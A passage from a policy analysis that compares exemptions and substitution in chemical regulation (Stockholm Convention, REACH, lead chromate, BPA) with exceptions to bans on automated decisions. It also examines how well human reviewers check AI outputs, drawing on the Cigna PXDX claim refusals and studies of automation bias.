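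The Commission also counts a safer substitute as an alternative if it performs somewhat worse, as long as society can accept the lower performance. Officials may assess either condition first and stop if a use fails it, so they don't have to study substitutes for a purely decorative use. The guidance recommends time limits in most cases and suggests that users could be required to submit plans for switching to an alternative. It has no legal effect until legislators write the test into a particular law.

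"Critical for the functioning of society" is a loose phrase. The Commission's examples include energy supply, data processing, defence, scientific research and the conservation of monuments, and many industries could claim a link to one of these. The condition on alternatives probably ends more exemptions. CFC inhalers stopped counting as essential once other inhalers worked as well, even though patients needed inhalers as much as ever.

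The alternative to letting AI make a barred decision is usually to have a person make it, which is already possible. A bank might still pass the test for software that blocks suspicious card payments, because no employee could examine a payment while the customer waits. An insurer that wanted to use software to refuse requests for surgery would find it harder to pass, since doctors can make those decisions. It would have to argue that doctors are too slow or too expensive, and someone would have to decide how much delay and cost society should accept.

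### Exemptions that lapse

Under the Stockholm Convention, each government registers for whichever of the treaty's exemptions it wants. The convention's *Revised review process for entries in the Register of Specific Exemptions* explains that a registration normally expires five years after the treaty's rules for the chemical concerned take effect. The conference of member governments can extend it by up to five more years. A government that wants an extension must submit a report justifying its continuing need, at least 12 months before the last conference ahead of the expiry date.

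Under the Stockholm Convention, a country's exemption ends if its government does nothing. Once no country is registered for an exemption, none may register for it again. The convention's *Register of Specific Exemptions* records that this had happened by May 2019 with lindane, a pesticide that doctors also used against head lice and scabies.

Governments can change an exemption's default term of five years. At the 2025 conference, South Korea asked for more time to use firefighting foams that contain two listed PFAS chemicals. It had decided to replace the foams but had not finished. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025), the conference granted four more years, to June 2030. The conference also listed medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, which make plastics flexible, with some exemptions that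 can last until 2041, including one for certain spare parts.

The same conference listed the insecticide chlorpyrifos for elimination, but exempted its use against locusts, leaf-cutting ants, cattle ticks, termites and borers in building foundations, and pests on specified crops. Governments proposed many of these during the negotiations, after the treaty's expert committee had reviewed which exemptions were justified. The governments cited food security and a lack of alternatives proven effective in their own countries.

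### Reopening the ban on UV-328

UV-328 protects plastics from sunlight. While the expert committee was reviewing it, the airline industry wrongly said it was already switching to alternatives in sealing tape and adhesives. After governments agreed to ban the substance in 2023, it turned up in those products, which affected nearly 4,000 aircraft destined for more than 60 countries. Ethiopia proposed a new exemption for aircraft, and in May 2025 the conference reopened a listing for the first time.

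The resulting exemption covers only use and expires by the end of 2030. Countries that rely on it must report every year on matters such as quantities and progress towards a phase-out, and the expert committee assesses their reports. The conference also strongly urged governments not to add exemptions in this way again.

The change had a good practical justification. Each aircraft contains eight or nine grams of UV-328, and the whole group contains roughly 35 kilograms. Without an exemption, countries waiting for aircraft could have broken the treaty by accepting them. Several had therefore opted out of the UV-328 listing altogether, so the ban did not bind them for any other use either. In such cases, a narrow exemption may protect more people than a strict ban that governments opt out of.

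Giulia Carlini, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, criticised the proposal while governments were still negotiating. She warned in an interview with Krishnamurthy (2025), published in *New proposal to add exemptions for a banned hazardous chemical*, that it could lead governments to reopen other bans. She thought the airlines' economic interests were behind Ethiopia's request. She also criticised the new exemptions for chlorpyrifos, which can harm children's developing brains, saying that governments' political choices were undermining the scientific recommendation. She argued that companies have no incentive to produce safer alternatives unless a rule restricts the harmful chemicals.

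Some negotiators worried that an industry would have less reason to give the committee accurate information if it could get an exemption later. This seems the most serious objection, because airlines benefited from an exemption that their industry might not have needed to seek so late if it had checked its supply chain. That exemption covers tiny amounts, though, and has an end date and reporting duties. The late exemptions for chlorpyrifos are harder to defend, since farmers use it outdoors and the committee had already considered the question. Governments are not always consistent about late exemptions. The EU asked others to stop adding them, but an observer recalled that it had requested some itself, for defence uses of chlorinated paraffins.

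Legislators who bar automated decisions could face a problem like the one with UV-328. A company may discover only after a ban takes effect that old software has been closing accounts on its own for years. An exemption of a few months, with a duty to report how many accounts it covers, would give the company time to change the system without reopening the whole entry.

### The lead chromate case

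Lead chromate pigments are bright and durable, so manufacturers used them in paint for bridges, cranes, warning signs and road markings. They are also carcinogenic and toxic for reproduction. In 2012 the EU put two of them, a yellow and a red, on REACH's authorisation list. From 21 May 2015, a company could sell them only if it had permission or had applied in time and was awaiting a decision. DCC Maastricht, a supplier, had applied in November 2013 for permission to sell each pigment for six uses.

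Under REACH, an applicant can get permission by showing either that the risks are adequately controlled, or that the benefits to society outweigh the risks and no suitable alternative exists. The Commission found that the risks were not adequately controlled, so permission depended on the second ground.

There was considerable evidence of alternatives to the pigments. One participant in the public consultation gave information suggesting that, under certain conditions, alternatives were on the EU market for all the uses. Two member states and Norway reported that nobody used the pigments for yellow road markings on their territory, and one of those member states had banned that use 20 years earlier. Even so, 23 member states voted for the authorisation, three voted against and two abstained. In September 2016 the Commission authorised sales of up to 2,100 tonnes of the yellow pigment and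 900 tonnes of the red a year.

The authorisation applied only where no other substance could technically achieve the performance needed. It also required companies using the pigments to send ECHA detailed evidence about alternatives by the end of June 2017. Sweden challenged the decision in *Sweden v Commission* (T-837/16). The EU's General Court annulled it in March 2019, and the Commission appealed.

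In *Commission v Sweden* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed on appeal that the Commission had authorised the pigments too early. The Commission's performance condition only repeated a requirement already in the law, so it identified no real limit on the uses. The Commission also asked for evidence on alternatives almost ten months after granting permission, which showed that it was still unsure whether any existed. It had to settle that question before granting permission.

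The Commission replied that it had been sure. It accepted that alternatives were on the market, but none performed as well as the pigments, and it had decided to allow no loss of performance. The judges held that a decision on this basis would also be unlawful. REACH aims to replace dangerous substances, and a rule that the replacement may never perform worse would often prevent any replacement. The judges did not specify how much loss of performance is acceptable.

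This reasoning suits barred decisions well. Without it, an insurer could claim that its software has no alternative because no doctor can read a file in two seconds. If some loss of speed is acceptable, the insurer has to show that the delay would cause real harm, for instance by leaving urgent patients without an answer.

### Who bears the risk of doubt

The case also settled that the applicant must show that no suitable alternative exists, and that the Commission must refuse the application if significant doubt remains after it has examined all the evidence. The Commission objected that no applicant could meet this standard, because scientific assessments always involve some uncertainty. The appeal judges answered that applicants do not need absolute certainty, and that the Commission may accept negligible doubts after a detailed examination.

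The European Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020) summarises the General Court's approach to granting permission when alternatives exist. A suitable alternative has to be safer and feasible in the EU, so a product that works only in the laboratory does not count. If the applicant cannot feasibly adopt a suitable alternative, the Commission may still grant permission when the benefits outweigh the risks. The applicant must then submit a *substitution plan*, which commits it to specific steps and a timetable for switching.

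In the Swedish Chemicals Agency's *The Court of Justice of the European Union supports Sweden* (2019), an agency official welcomed the first ruling because it should reward companies that replace hazardous substances early. This is a fair point, because a company that has paid to develop a lead-free paint loses business if its competitors can keep selling leaded paint. But the rule helps only if the Commission applies it. The campaign network IPEN complained at the time of the judgment that the Commission had rejected almost none of nearly 200 applications, even where the evidence had significant problems.

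Under the same rule, a platform that wanted an exemption for its fraud software would have to show its error rates and explain why its managers could not decide instead. If it had kept no records of wrongful closures, it would not get the exemption.

### What happens while an application is pending

Annulling the authorisation would have kept the pigments on the market, although the General Court assumed it would remove them at once. REACH lets a company that applies on time continue selling until the Commission decides, and after the annulment there was no decision. DCC Maastricht could therefore have sold the pigments without the annual limits and resumed two uses for which its permission would otherwise have ended in May 2019. To avoid this, the appeal judges kept the unlawful authorisation in effect until the Commission made a new decision.

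The Commission has three months to draft a decision after it receives the expert committees' opinions, but it took 14.5 months on average, according to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances*, issued in October 2024. Only 38 of 189 completed procedures ended within a year of the opinions, and the slowest took 54 months. In the meantime, applicants could keep using the substances without any of the conditions that the Commission might later impose.

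The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions and can open inquiries independently, was concerned that some companies might exploit this by submitting weak applications. ECHA's first check covered only whether an application contained the required parts, not whether the information in them was good enough. The Ombudsman recommended that the Commission promptly dismiss applications with insufficient information.

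The Commission blamed the delays on an unexpected flood of applications, disagreements between member states and the work of applying the new court rulings. It also argued that companies could challenge refusals in court because its expert committees had supported almost all the applications. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances*, from June 2025, accepted that some of these factors may have contributed to the delays but maintained the finding of maladministration. The Commission agreed to publish fuller records of its meetings with member states but did not accept the recommendation on prompt dismissals. It did cite the lead chromate application as one it had since proposed to refuse.

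These delays weaken the rule on proof considerably. A company with a poor case should eventually lose, but it can gain a year or more of sales by applying. Banning the use until the Commission decides would remove that advantage, but a slow decision could then force a company with a good case to close a factory. A compromise would let the use continue under standard limits, such as a cap on quantity, from the day of the application. The applicant would then also have a reason to want a quick decision.

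### Exceptions and waivers in AI rules

Three sets of AI rules differ in which uses they exempt, for how long and on whose proof. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions. The AI Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places, except for certain searches and threats. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, governs how US federal agencies use AI.

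| Exemption | When it ends | Who proves the need | While a request is pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22: contract, law or explicit consent | No fixed date, though people can withdraw consent and legislators can repeal a law | The company, usually only after someone challenges it; legislators, for decisions that a law authorises | The company needs no individual permission, so it can start at once |
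| AI Act: live face recognition by police | When the authorised period is over | The police, to a judge or an independent authority | The police must wait, except in urgent cases |
| M-25-21: waiver of a required safeguard | No fixed date, though the agency can revoke it | The agency, to its own chief AI officer | The agency must follow the safeguard until the officer signs the waiver |

#### Article 22's exceptions

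None of Article 22's three exceptions requires a benefit to society. A shop that wants to decide instantly whether a customer may pay in instalments can rely on its contract with her, even if the purchase is not essential.

The decision must still be "necessary" for the contract. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities revised in 2018, the company should consider whether a less intrusive method would work, which resembles the search for alternatives in chemical law. The guidelines give the example of an employer with tens of thousands of applicants for one job, which may need software to remove irrelevant applications. In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting companies use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision, which would largely remove the need to consider alternatives.

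Consent is a weaker protection when the person depends on the company. A courier who can refuse only by giving up her work has little choice, and EU law treats consent as doubtful where one side has much more power. Under the exception for decisions authorised by law, a legislature considers whether they are needed and must also provide safeguards. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. But she has to find out about the decision and object to it, whereas a chemical company must make its case before it receives an authorisation.

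#### Police face recognition

The AI Act's narrow exceptions let police use live face recognition to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. Police may also use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. The exceptions apply only in member states that have passed a law permitting them.

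Before each use, the police need authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority, which must have objective evidence or clear indications that the use is necessary and proportionate. The authorisation must limit the time, the area and the people sought. In an urgent case, the police may start first but must request authorisation within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results.

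This is the strictest of the three on proof and time, and the police gain little by delaying. Its weak point is probably the quality of the judicial check, since a judge who receives an urgent request at night may have only the police's account to go on. Even with authorisation, the Act bars any decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person if it is based solely on the system's output.

#### Waivers for US federal agencies

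M-25-21 requires safeguards, including human oversight, for "high-impact" AI, but it contains no general ban on automated decisions. High-impact AI covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a safeguard for a particular system after a written assessment of the system's risks. The officer must find that the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations.

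The first ground makes sense where a human check would be dangerous, for instance because it would delay an urgent warning. The second is much looser than the essential-use test because it does not require the agency to show that it has no alternative. An agency with a large backlog of benefit claims might argue that human oversight impedes critical operations, even though it could hire more staff.

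The officer who grants a waiver works for the agency that wants it, and no outside body has to approve it first. Officers must keep a central record of waivers and report them to the Office of Management and Budget, which gives outsiders some chance to object. A chemical company, by contrast, cannot authorise its own pigments and then notify the Commission.

### Exemptions for barred decisions

Chemical regulators set end dates for exemptions partly because they expect someone to invent a safer substitute. Time limits would serve a different purpose on a list of barred decisions, because the substitute is a person, who is available from the start, while the software changes. A platform that updates its fraud software every few weeks could hold a five-year exemption long after replacing the version the regulator examined. An exemption based on test results should therefore end, or at least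 require new tests, when the software changes substantially. An exemption for decisions about expired licences could last longer, because the software only compares two dates.

Because people can make these decisions instead, there is also a weaker case for letting a company continue while its application is pending. A paint manufacturer that has to stop using a pigment may have nothing to sell, but a platform that has to stop closing accounts automatically can ask its managers to decide until the regulator rules, although this is slower and adds to its wage bill.

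## Human review as the replacement for the barred automation

A company barred from letting software decide alone usually keeps the software and adds a person to check its output. This is *substitution*, replacing what the law bars with something else that does the same job. Chemical regulators have found that a substitute can be as harmful as what it replaces, and human review can fail in a similar way.

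### From bisphenol A to bisphenol S

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) to make hard plastics and the linings of food cans. They also used to coat till receipts with it, because it helps the print appear when the printer heats the paper. BPA can mimic the hormone oestrogen. The EU banned it from plastic baby bottles in 2011. Since January 2020, REACH's restriction list has also limited BPA to less than 0.02% of the weight of heat-printed paper, mainly to protect the unborn children of cashiers who handle receipts all day.

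Many paper makers switched to bisphenol S (BPS), a close chemical relative of BPA that does the same job in the paper. This was legal because the entry named only BPA. But a 2015 review of 32 laboratory and animal studies by Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden had already found that the hormonal effects of BPS and another relative were about as strong as BPA's. Such studies cannot establish how many people BPS has harmed, but the EU later classified it as toxic for reproduction, and in January 2023 ECHA put it on the candidate list of substances of very high concern.

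This is the standard example of regrettable substitution. Regulators can try to prevent it by giving guidance on the substitute as well as banning the original. *Quick Views for the Conferences of the Parties* (2025), from the campaign network IPEN, asked governments that were about to ban one family of PFAS to recommend against replacing it with other PFAS, as they had for two earlier listings.

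A ban on sole automation has the same weakness as the BPA entry if it accepts any human as a substitute. An opinion piece in Tech Policy Press argues that companies can avoid the GDPR's protections by setting up a human review department, without seriously reconsidering the technology. Unlike BPS, which has the same properties in every receipt, human review varies in quality with how much time, information and freedom the reviewer has, so a regulator can improve it.

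Much of the current criticism of human review goes back to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021). Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and compared those requirements with research on what people can do. He found that people are mostly unable to perform the required oversight. The policies also make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because officials can point to the human whenever someone objects. Green proposed that agencies should have to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

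His criticism has had limited effect on legislators. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PXDX at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. The system compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each illness. When a claim did not match, the system marked it for refusal and sent it to a company doctor. The doctors signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal documents showed that they had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, and that each took an average of 1.2 seconds. A former Cigna doctor said that refusing 50 took about ten seconds.

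Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to elaborate. Several former doctors and executives gave accounts of the system that matched the documents. One of them was Alan Muney, the doctor who developed it, who defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse.

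One of the 300,000 claims concerned Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with bone pain. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test because it was not "medically necessary", although the test had found the vitamin D deficiency his own doctor suspected. The doctor who signed the letter had refused about 60,000 claims that month. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

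Cigna's PXDX system matched codes against a list, which is far simpler than what today's AI does, but the doctors' role would have been the same with a more capable system. Insurance rules in many states already required a doctor to review refusals on medical grounds. The doctors' signatures made Cigna appear to comply, although the list in effect determined the decisions.

The second doctor's reasoning also suggests that speed is not the only problem. He apparently looked at the records, or at least referred to them, and still gave a reason that would rule out almost any first diagnosis.

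### State laws that reserve refusals to clinicians

The California Legislature responded to worries about such systems with *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), which the governor signed that September. The bill bars an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may decide whether care is medically necessary. That clinician must review and consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

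State law already reserved such refusals to clinicians, so the main additions are an explicit ban on software making them and a description of what the clinician must consider. The description matters more than the ban. A Cigna doctor who refused 50 claims in ten seconds could have argued that he, not the software, made the decisions, but he could not plausibly have argued that he considered each patient's medical history.

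The law sets a maximum time for decisions but no minimum. An insurer has up to five business days once it has the information it needs, or 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat. These limits protect patients from delay, but they also give an understaffed insurer a reason to hurry its reviewers. The law also requires a refusal sent to the treating doctor to include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for it, which may slow reviewers down a little.

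Other states word the rule differently. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually and exercise independent judgement "without relying solely on recommendations from any other source", as the American Medical Association summarises it. This also prohibits a director from simply copying a nurse's recommendation. Georgia's law lets AI take part in decisions but requires a licensed provider to review and approve any refusal, according to Holland & Knight (2026). If "approve" means only a signature, a reviewer handling a batch of 50 refusals could satisfy Georgia's law more easily than Arizona's.

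The number of states with such laws has grown quickly. In October 2025 Public Citizen's *State Legislation Regulating Use of AI in Healthcare Coverage Decisions* listed five that had enacted one. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) names thirteen, seven of which passed their laws in 2026. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* adds Minnesota, and Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025) includes Indiana and North Dakota, which would bring the total to sixteen.

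A strict count would be lower, because some of these laws do something slightly different. The Illinois statute of 2026, for instance, concerns *downcoding*, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. That statute also does not take effect until 2028, and the laws in Colorado, Georgia and Utah do not take effect until January 2027.

These laws also leave out many patients. Most American workers with employer health insurance are in plans that the employer funds itself, and KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that federal law generally exempts such plans from state insurance rules. Federal law requires a "full and fair" review of claims under these plans, but the government has not specified what that means when an insurer uses AI. For Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public scheme for older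 people, a separate federal rule requires a health professional to review refusals based on medical necessity.

### Whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Cigna's doctors could not have caught many mistakes without opening the files. Reviewers who look at the case may still accept a wrong recommendation because a machine made it, a tendency called *automation bias*. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four others. Five of those nine recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site that pays for small online tasks, and gave them work they knew little about, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend.

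The four studies that found no automation bias all tested experts on tasks that resembled their normal work. When studies of that kind did find the bias, the evidence was much weaker. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to check.

This encouraging finding about experts may not apply when they are in a hurry. Participants on Mechanical Turk earn more by finishing quickly. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared, so those doctors may have had more in common with the Mechanical Turk participants than with the experts in the studies.

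Research on courts gives mixed results on how much algorithms influence people's decisions. The review *Man and machine* (2026) describes one experiment in which people changed their prediction after seeing an algorithm's advice in only 7% of cases, and another study in which judges followed a risk score's recommendations 70% of the time. These percentages are hard to interpret alone, since a careful reviewer should usually agree with a good algorithm. Accuracy is more informative. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw an algorithm's recommendation predicted better than people who did not, but significantly worse than the algorithm by itself, so their changes made the result worse on average.

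Some judges do better than the algorithm. According to *Man and machine*, adding information to a statistical model improved its predictions of these judges' decisions but worsened its predictions of the other judges' decisions. One explanation is that the better judges use relevant facts that the algorithm does not have. If so, human review helps when the reviewer knows something the algorithm doesn't, and a reviewer who sees only a score and a "confirm" button is unlikely to improve the decision.

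*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent result. When a debt collector sues someone who does not respond, an American court can rule for the collector by default. Court staff are supposed to check first that the claim meets the legal requirements. In Los Angeles, they have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements, and the average file in the paper's sample was 55 pages long.

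Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted such a judgment. They found that the collector should have lost in 4% of them because of a serious defect, such as suing after the time limit had passed, and had asked for too much money in 10%. No AI was involved, so these were failures of hurried human review. The 4% is only seven or eight cases from one court, and the true rate could easily be half or double that. Still, the court handles up to 30,000 such requests a year, so even a 2% rate would mean up to 600 people wrongly ordered to pay.

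They then built an assistant that checks each file against seven requirements and gives a recommendation with highlighted quotations from the documents. In a controlled experiment with 66 law students, those who used it were 25.9% faster and, on the average requirement, 6.0% more accurate than those who worked alone. The gains were largest, with up to 62% fewer errors, on requirements that involved a long search through the file.

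The quotations are probably an important reason for this. Earlier research had found that free-form explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, while evidence they can check tends to reduce over-reliance. A student who doubted that a debt was recent enough could look at the highlighted date. But the students had more time and resources than court staff do. In addition, a reviewer who reads only the highlighted passages will miss any defect that the software missed.

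More research does not always help a reviewer catch an AI's errors. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers from an AI they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". In one, people who researched a question online became more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. They may have looked for support for the answer rather than reasons to disagree with it.

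All of this evidence shares a limitation. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most empirical work on oversight uses controlled and mostly artificial tasks, so less is known about what reviewers do in their jobs, including those who answer approval prompts from AI agents. The experiments support only the modest conclusion that review can work when the reviewer understands the subject, has time and can check the recommendation against the original documents. Cigna's doctors had medical training, but they spent 1.2 seconds on each PXDX refusal and did not open the patients' files.

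### What real review costs, and who pays

Cigna's 300,000 reviews take 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and would take 50,000 hours at ten minutes each. Cigna made the refusals in two months, so it would have needed roughly 175 full-time reviewers to spend ten minutes on each one.

Suppose a reviewing doctor costs the company $150 an hour. Each ten-minute review then costs $25, and reviewing a full year of refusals at the same pace, or 1.8 million, would cost $45 million. Cigna said it covered or administered plans for 18 million people, so the extra cost would be about $2.50 per person per year. That seems affordable, even if the true figure were several times higher.

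For a single claim, human review can cost more than the insurer saves by refusing it. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PXDX list. According to ProPublica, it expected to refuse 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. A $25 review would use up less than a fifth of that saving. But former executives said that processing a refusal in the usual way, with a nurse and then a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars. At that price, Cigna would do better to pay the claim.

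Before Cigna added the test to the list, it paid every claim for it without looking at the file. A rule that requires real review might therefore produce less review than its drafters expect, because insurers would stop contesting small claims. Patients like van Terheyden would benefit, but everyone who pays premiums would bear the cost of any unnecessary tests. That cost is Muney's main argument for the system.

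If the insurer neither pays the claims nor hires enough staff, patients wait. Thirty reviewers working at ten minutes a case could have decided about 51,000 of the 300,000 cases in those two months. PXDX dealt with care that patients had already received, so most patients would have been waiting for money. Under *prior authorisation*, the insurer has to agree before treatment, so patients wait for the treatment itself.

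Automation does not guarantee speed either. Since January 2026, Medicare has been testing AI for prior authorisation of selected services in six states. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reported that doctors and patients described the trial as full of red tape. According to Manatt Health, one of the contractors, Vertix Health, missed the required 72-hour limit for decisions.

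A reviewer with real power to change a decision can also harm people through mistakes or prejudice. *Man and machine* describes research on sentencing in which judges' departures from an algorithm's recommendations were associated with longer sentences for Black people, possibly because of bias. Evaluations of human review should therefore subtract the errors it introduces from those it catches.

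### Ways to improve the reviewer's work

The most direct remedy is to give the reviewer independent information, meaning facts the software did not use or a source for checking its output. For a refused blood test, this would include the patient's notes and perhaps a call to the doctor who ordered it. SB 1120 is a step toward this, while California's employment law, SB 947, lets an employer corroborate a result with the same data that produced it. A drafter could also require reviewers to record their own view before they see the recommendation, at least in a sample of cases. This would keep the software from influencing their first impression, but it would lose some of the time the software saves.

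A *time minimum* is easier to enforce, since the company's system records when a reviewer opens and closes a file. Choosing the minimum is harder. In early 2022, Cigna's dashboards allowed four minutes for a prior authorisation, according to a ProPublica report reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. Day, who worked at Cigna, recalled medical directors complaining that they could not do the job well in that time. The Los Angeles court also has about four minutes per case. The research assistants whom Worledge and colleagues trained to check the same kind of file took 14.1 minutes on average.

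A fixed minimum review time for every case would waste time on easy ones, and a reviewer could meet it by leaving a file open without reading it. A daily limit on cases seems better, because it lets the reviewer move time from easy cases to hard ones. At an average of ten minutes per case, a doctor can review 48 cases in an eight-hour day, or about 2,000 in two months. The doctor who refused van Terheyden's claim refused 121,000 in two months, so an inspector could tell from the count alone that something was wrong.

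Neither remedy shows whether the reviewer catches mistakes. An *override audit* is meant to test this, but counting overrides is not enough. A better audit would add test cases with recommendations known to be wrong and count how many the reviewer rejects. Ten may be enough to identify a reviewer who approves recommendations without checking them, because a reviewer who normally catches 80% of mistakes has about a one in ten million chance of missing all ten.

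The test cases would have to look real, and someone independent should write them, because an insurer that writes its own can make the mistakes in them obvious. An auditor should also have other doctors re-examine a random sample of real refusals to find wrongful ones that the reviewers introduced themselves. Existing laws provide some of the necessary powers. SB 1120 opens insurers' software to inspection, and RISE notes that Washington requires annual reports on refusals made with AI. Maryland's insurance commissioner can investigate a significant increase in refusals. But counting refusals does not show how many were wrong.

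A right of appeal helps only people who use it. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX refusal. Nationally, insurers refused more than 49 million claims in 2021 and customers appealed fewer than 0.2% of them, according to Josh Becker, who wrote SB 1120, in West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). If 10% of Cigna's 300,000 refusals were wrong, and 5% of those patients appealed and won, Cigna would correct 1,500 wrong refusals and leave 28,500 in place.

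Appeals also favour people with time and knowledge, and it took a doctor seven months to recover $350. AI may make appealing easier, since KFF notes that patients can now use it to write appeal letters from their medical records and plan documents. An insurer could also send a random share of refusals to an outside reviewer, whether or not the patient complains.

The most drastic remedy is to remove the automated score, so that the reviewer has nothing to defer to. That makes sense if the score is poor or if people cannot resist following it. It would have been a mistake in the Los Angeles experiment, where the students without the assistant were slower and made more errors. For small insurance claims, it might mean that the insurer pays them all, as Cigna once did with the nerve test.

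A less drastic version bars software only from refusing requests. Iowa lets AI carry out the first review but forbids insurers to use it as the sole basis for a refusal. This restricts insurers relatively little, because they mostly use AI for approvals. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* cites a survey in which about three in four plans used AI for approvals, while 8–12% used it to support refusals. The rule saves doctors' time for the cases that can hurt a patient. However, doctors then receive only files that the software did not approve, which may incline them to refuse.

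For refusals of medical cover, the best combination is probably automatic approval, access to the full file, a daily limit on cases and an audit with planted mistakes. The limit is an easy way to prevent the worst abuses, and of the four, only the audit directly tests whether the review works. Appeals are also worth having, but they are a poor main safeguard because few patients use them.

### When a tested machine would do better

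Some companies will not pay for real review, and some regulators will not enforce it. In those cases it may be better to let well-tested software decide and to make appeals easy. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 3% of the 300,000 claims, or 9,000. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on each claim will catch almost none of these mistakes. If the insurer tests and improves the software until it wrongly refuses 1%, or 3,000, and half of those patients appeal and win, 1,500 wrongful refusals remain. A ten-minute review of each refusal by the original software would take 50,000 hours and, if it caught 80% of the mistakes, would leave 1,800.

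These numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on the appeals. If only 5% of patients appealed, the improved machine would leave 2,850 wrongful refusals, which is worse than real review but far better than the 1.2-second reviews. The comparison also assumes that the insurer would improve its software once it no longer had to employ reviewers. It might keep the savings instead, so the permission would have to depend on published test results.

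The tester also needs to know which refusals were wrong, and past decisions are a poor guide to that. Tahir and Norman, in *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow*, report a warning from Stanford researchers about training AI on a system already full of wrongful refusals. A machine trained and tested on Cigna's 2022 decisions could score highly by refusing vitamin D tests. Worledge and colleagues avoided this problem by having three research assistants check each case afresh, without relying on the court's decision, and taking the majority view. Insurers could have several independent doctors do the same with a sample of claims, which would take a lot of doctors' time, but only for the sample.

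Insurers do not have this choice under SB 1120, which bars software from refusing care however well it performs. An insurer that wanted an exemption on the chemical model would also have to prove that doctors could not do the work, which would be difficult when the cost is a few dollars per customer. If legislators barred a decision on principle, better test results would be irrelevant. But signing 50 decisions in a batch does not satisfy the principle either, because nobody has considered any of the 50 patients.

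## Delay between evidence of harm and a ban

Cigna was already using its PXDX system in 2014, but outsiders didn't learn how it worked until 2023, at least nine years later. California barred software from refusing care in 2024, less than two years after the facts became public.

Chemical bans take longer, and again most of the time seems to pass before anyone proposes a rule. Officials gather evidence of harm, someone drafts a proposal, experts give opinions on it, politicians decide, and companies get a transition period before the ban applies.

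### Where the years go

The fullest timings for the EU come from the European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a network of environmental campaign groups, which examined 1,109 chemical dossiers in 2022. EEB's *Need for speed on chemical protections in Europe* puts the time between concern about a chemical and control of it at about a decade. Officials typically spend 1 year and 8 months discussing what to do, then take another 5 years and 7 months to adopt a restriction, or 9 years and 3 months if they use the authorisation route.

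That decade leaves out the time it takes to establish that a chemical is hazardous, which officials do not record. The EEB cites an estimate of 12 years for this, with five spent checking the data companies submit and seven evaluating the substance. Restricting a chemical that went through all of these steps would take about 19 years.

*Restrictions Roadblock report* (Hermann, Duguy and colleagues, 2026), a review by the EEB and the environmental law group ClientEarth, divides the restriction procedure into smaller steps. The table combines the two sets of figures.

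| Stage | Legal limit | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence of hazard | None | About 12 years (an estimate) |
| Discussing which control to use | None | 1 year 8 months |
| Preparing the proposal | 12 months | About 18 months |
| Expert opinions | 12 months, or 15 with an extension | About 18 months |
| Political decision | 3 months for the Commission's draft, then a vote and 3 months of scrutiny | About 18 months |
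| Transition period | Depends on the entry | About 18 months |

Gathering evidence accounts for most of the delay, even if the estimate is several years too high. It may well be, since not every chemical needs both the data check and the full evaluation. The delay arises partly because a company can start selling a chemical within about three weeks, usually before anyone outside the company understands the hazards. Of the company dossiers ECHA checked, 93% lacked vital information on hazard or exposure. The share across all dossiers would be lower if ECHA mostly checks the ones it already doubts.

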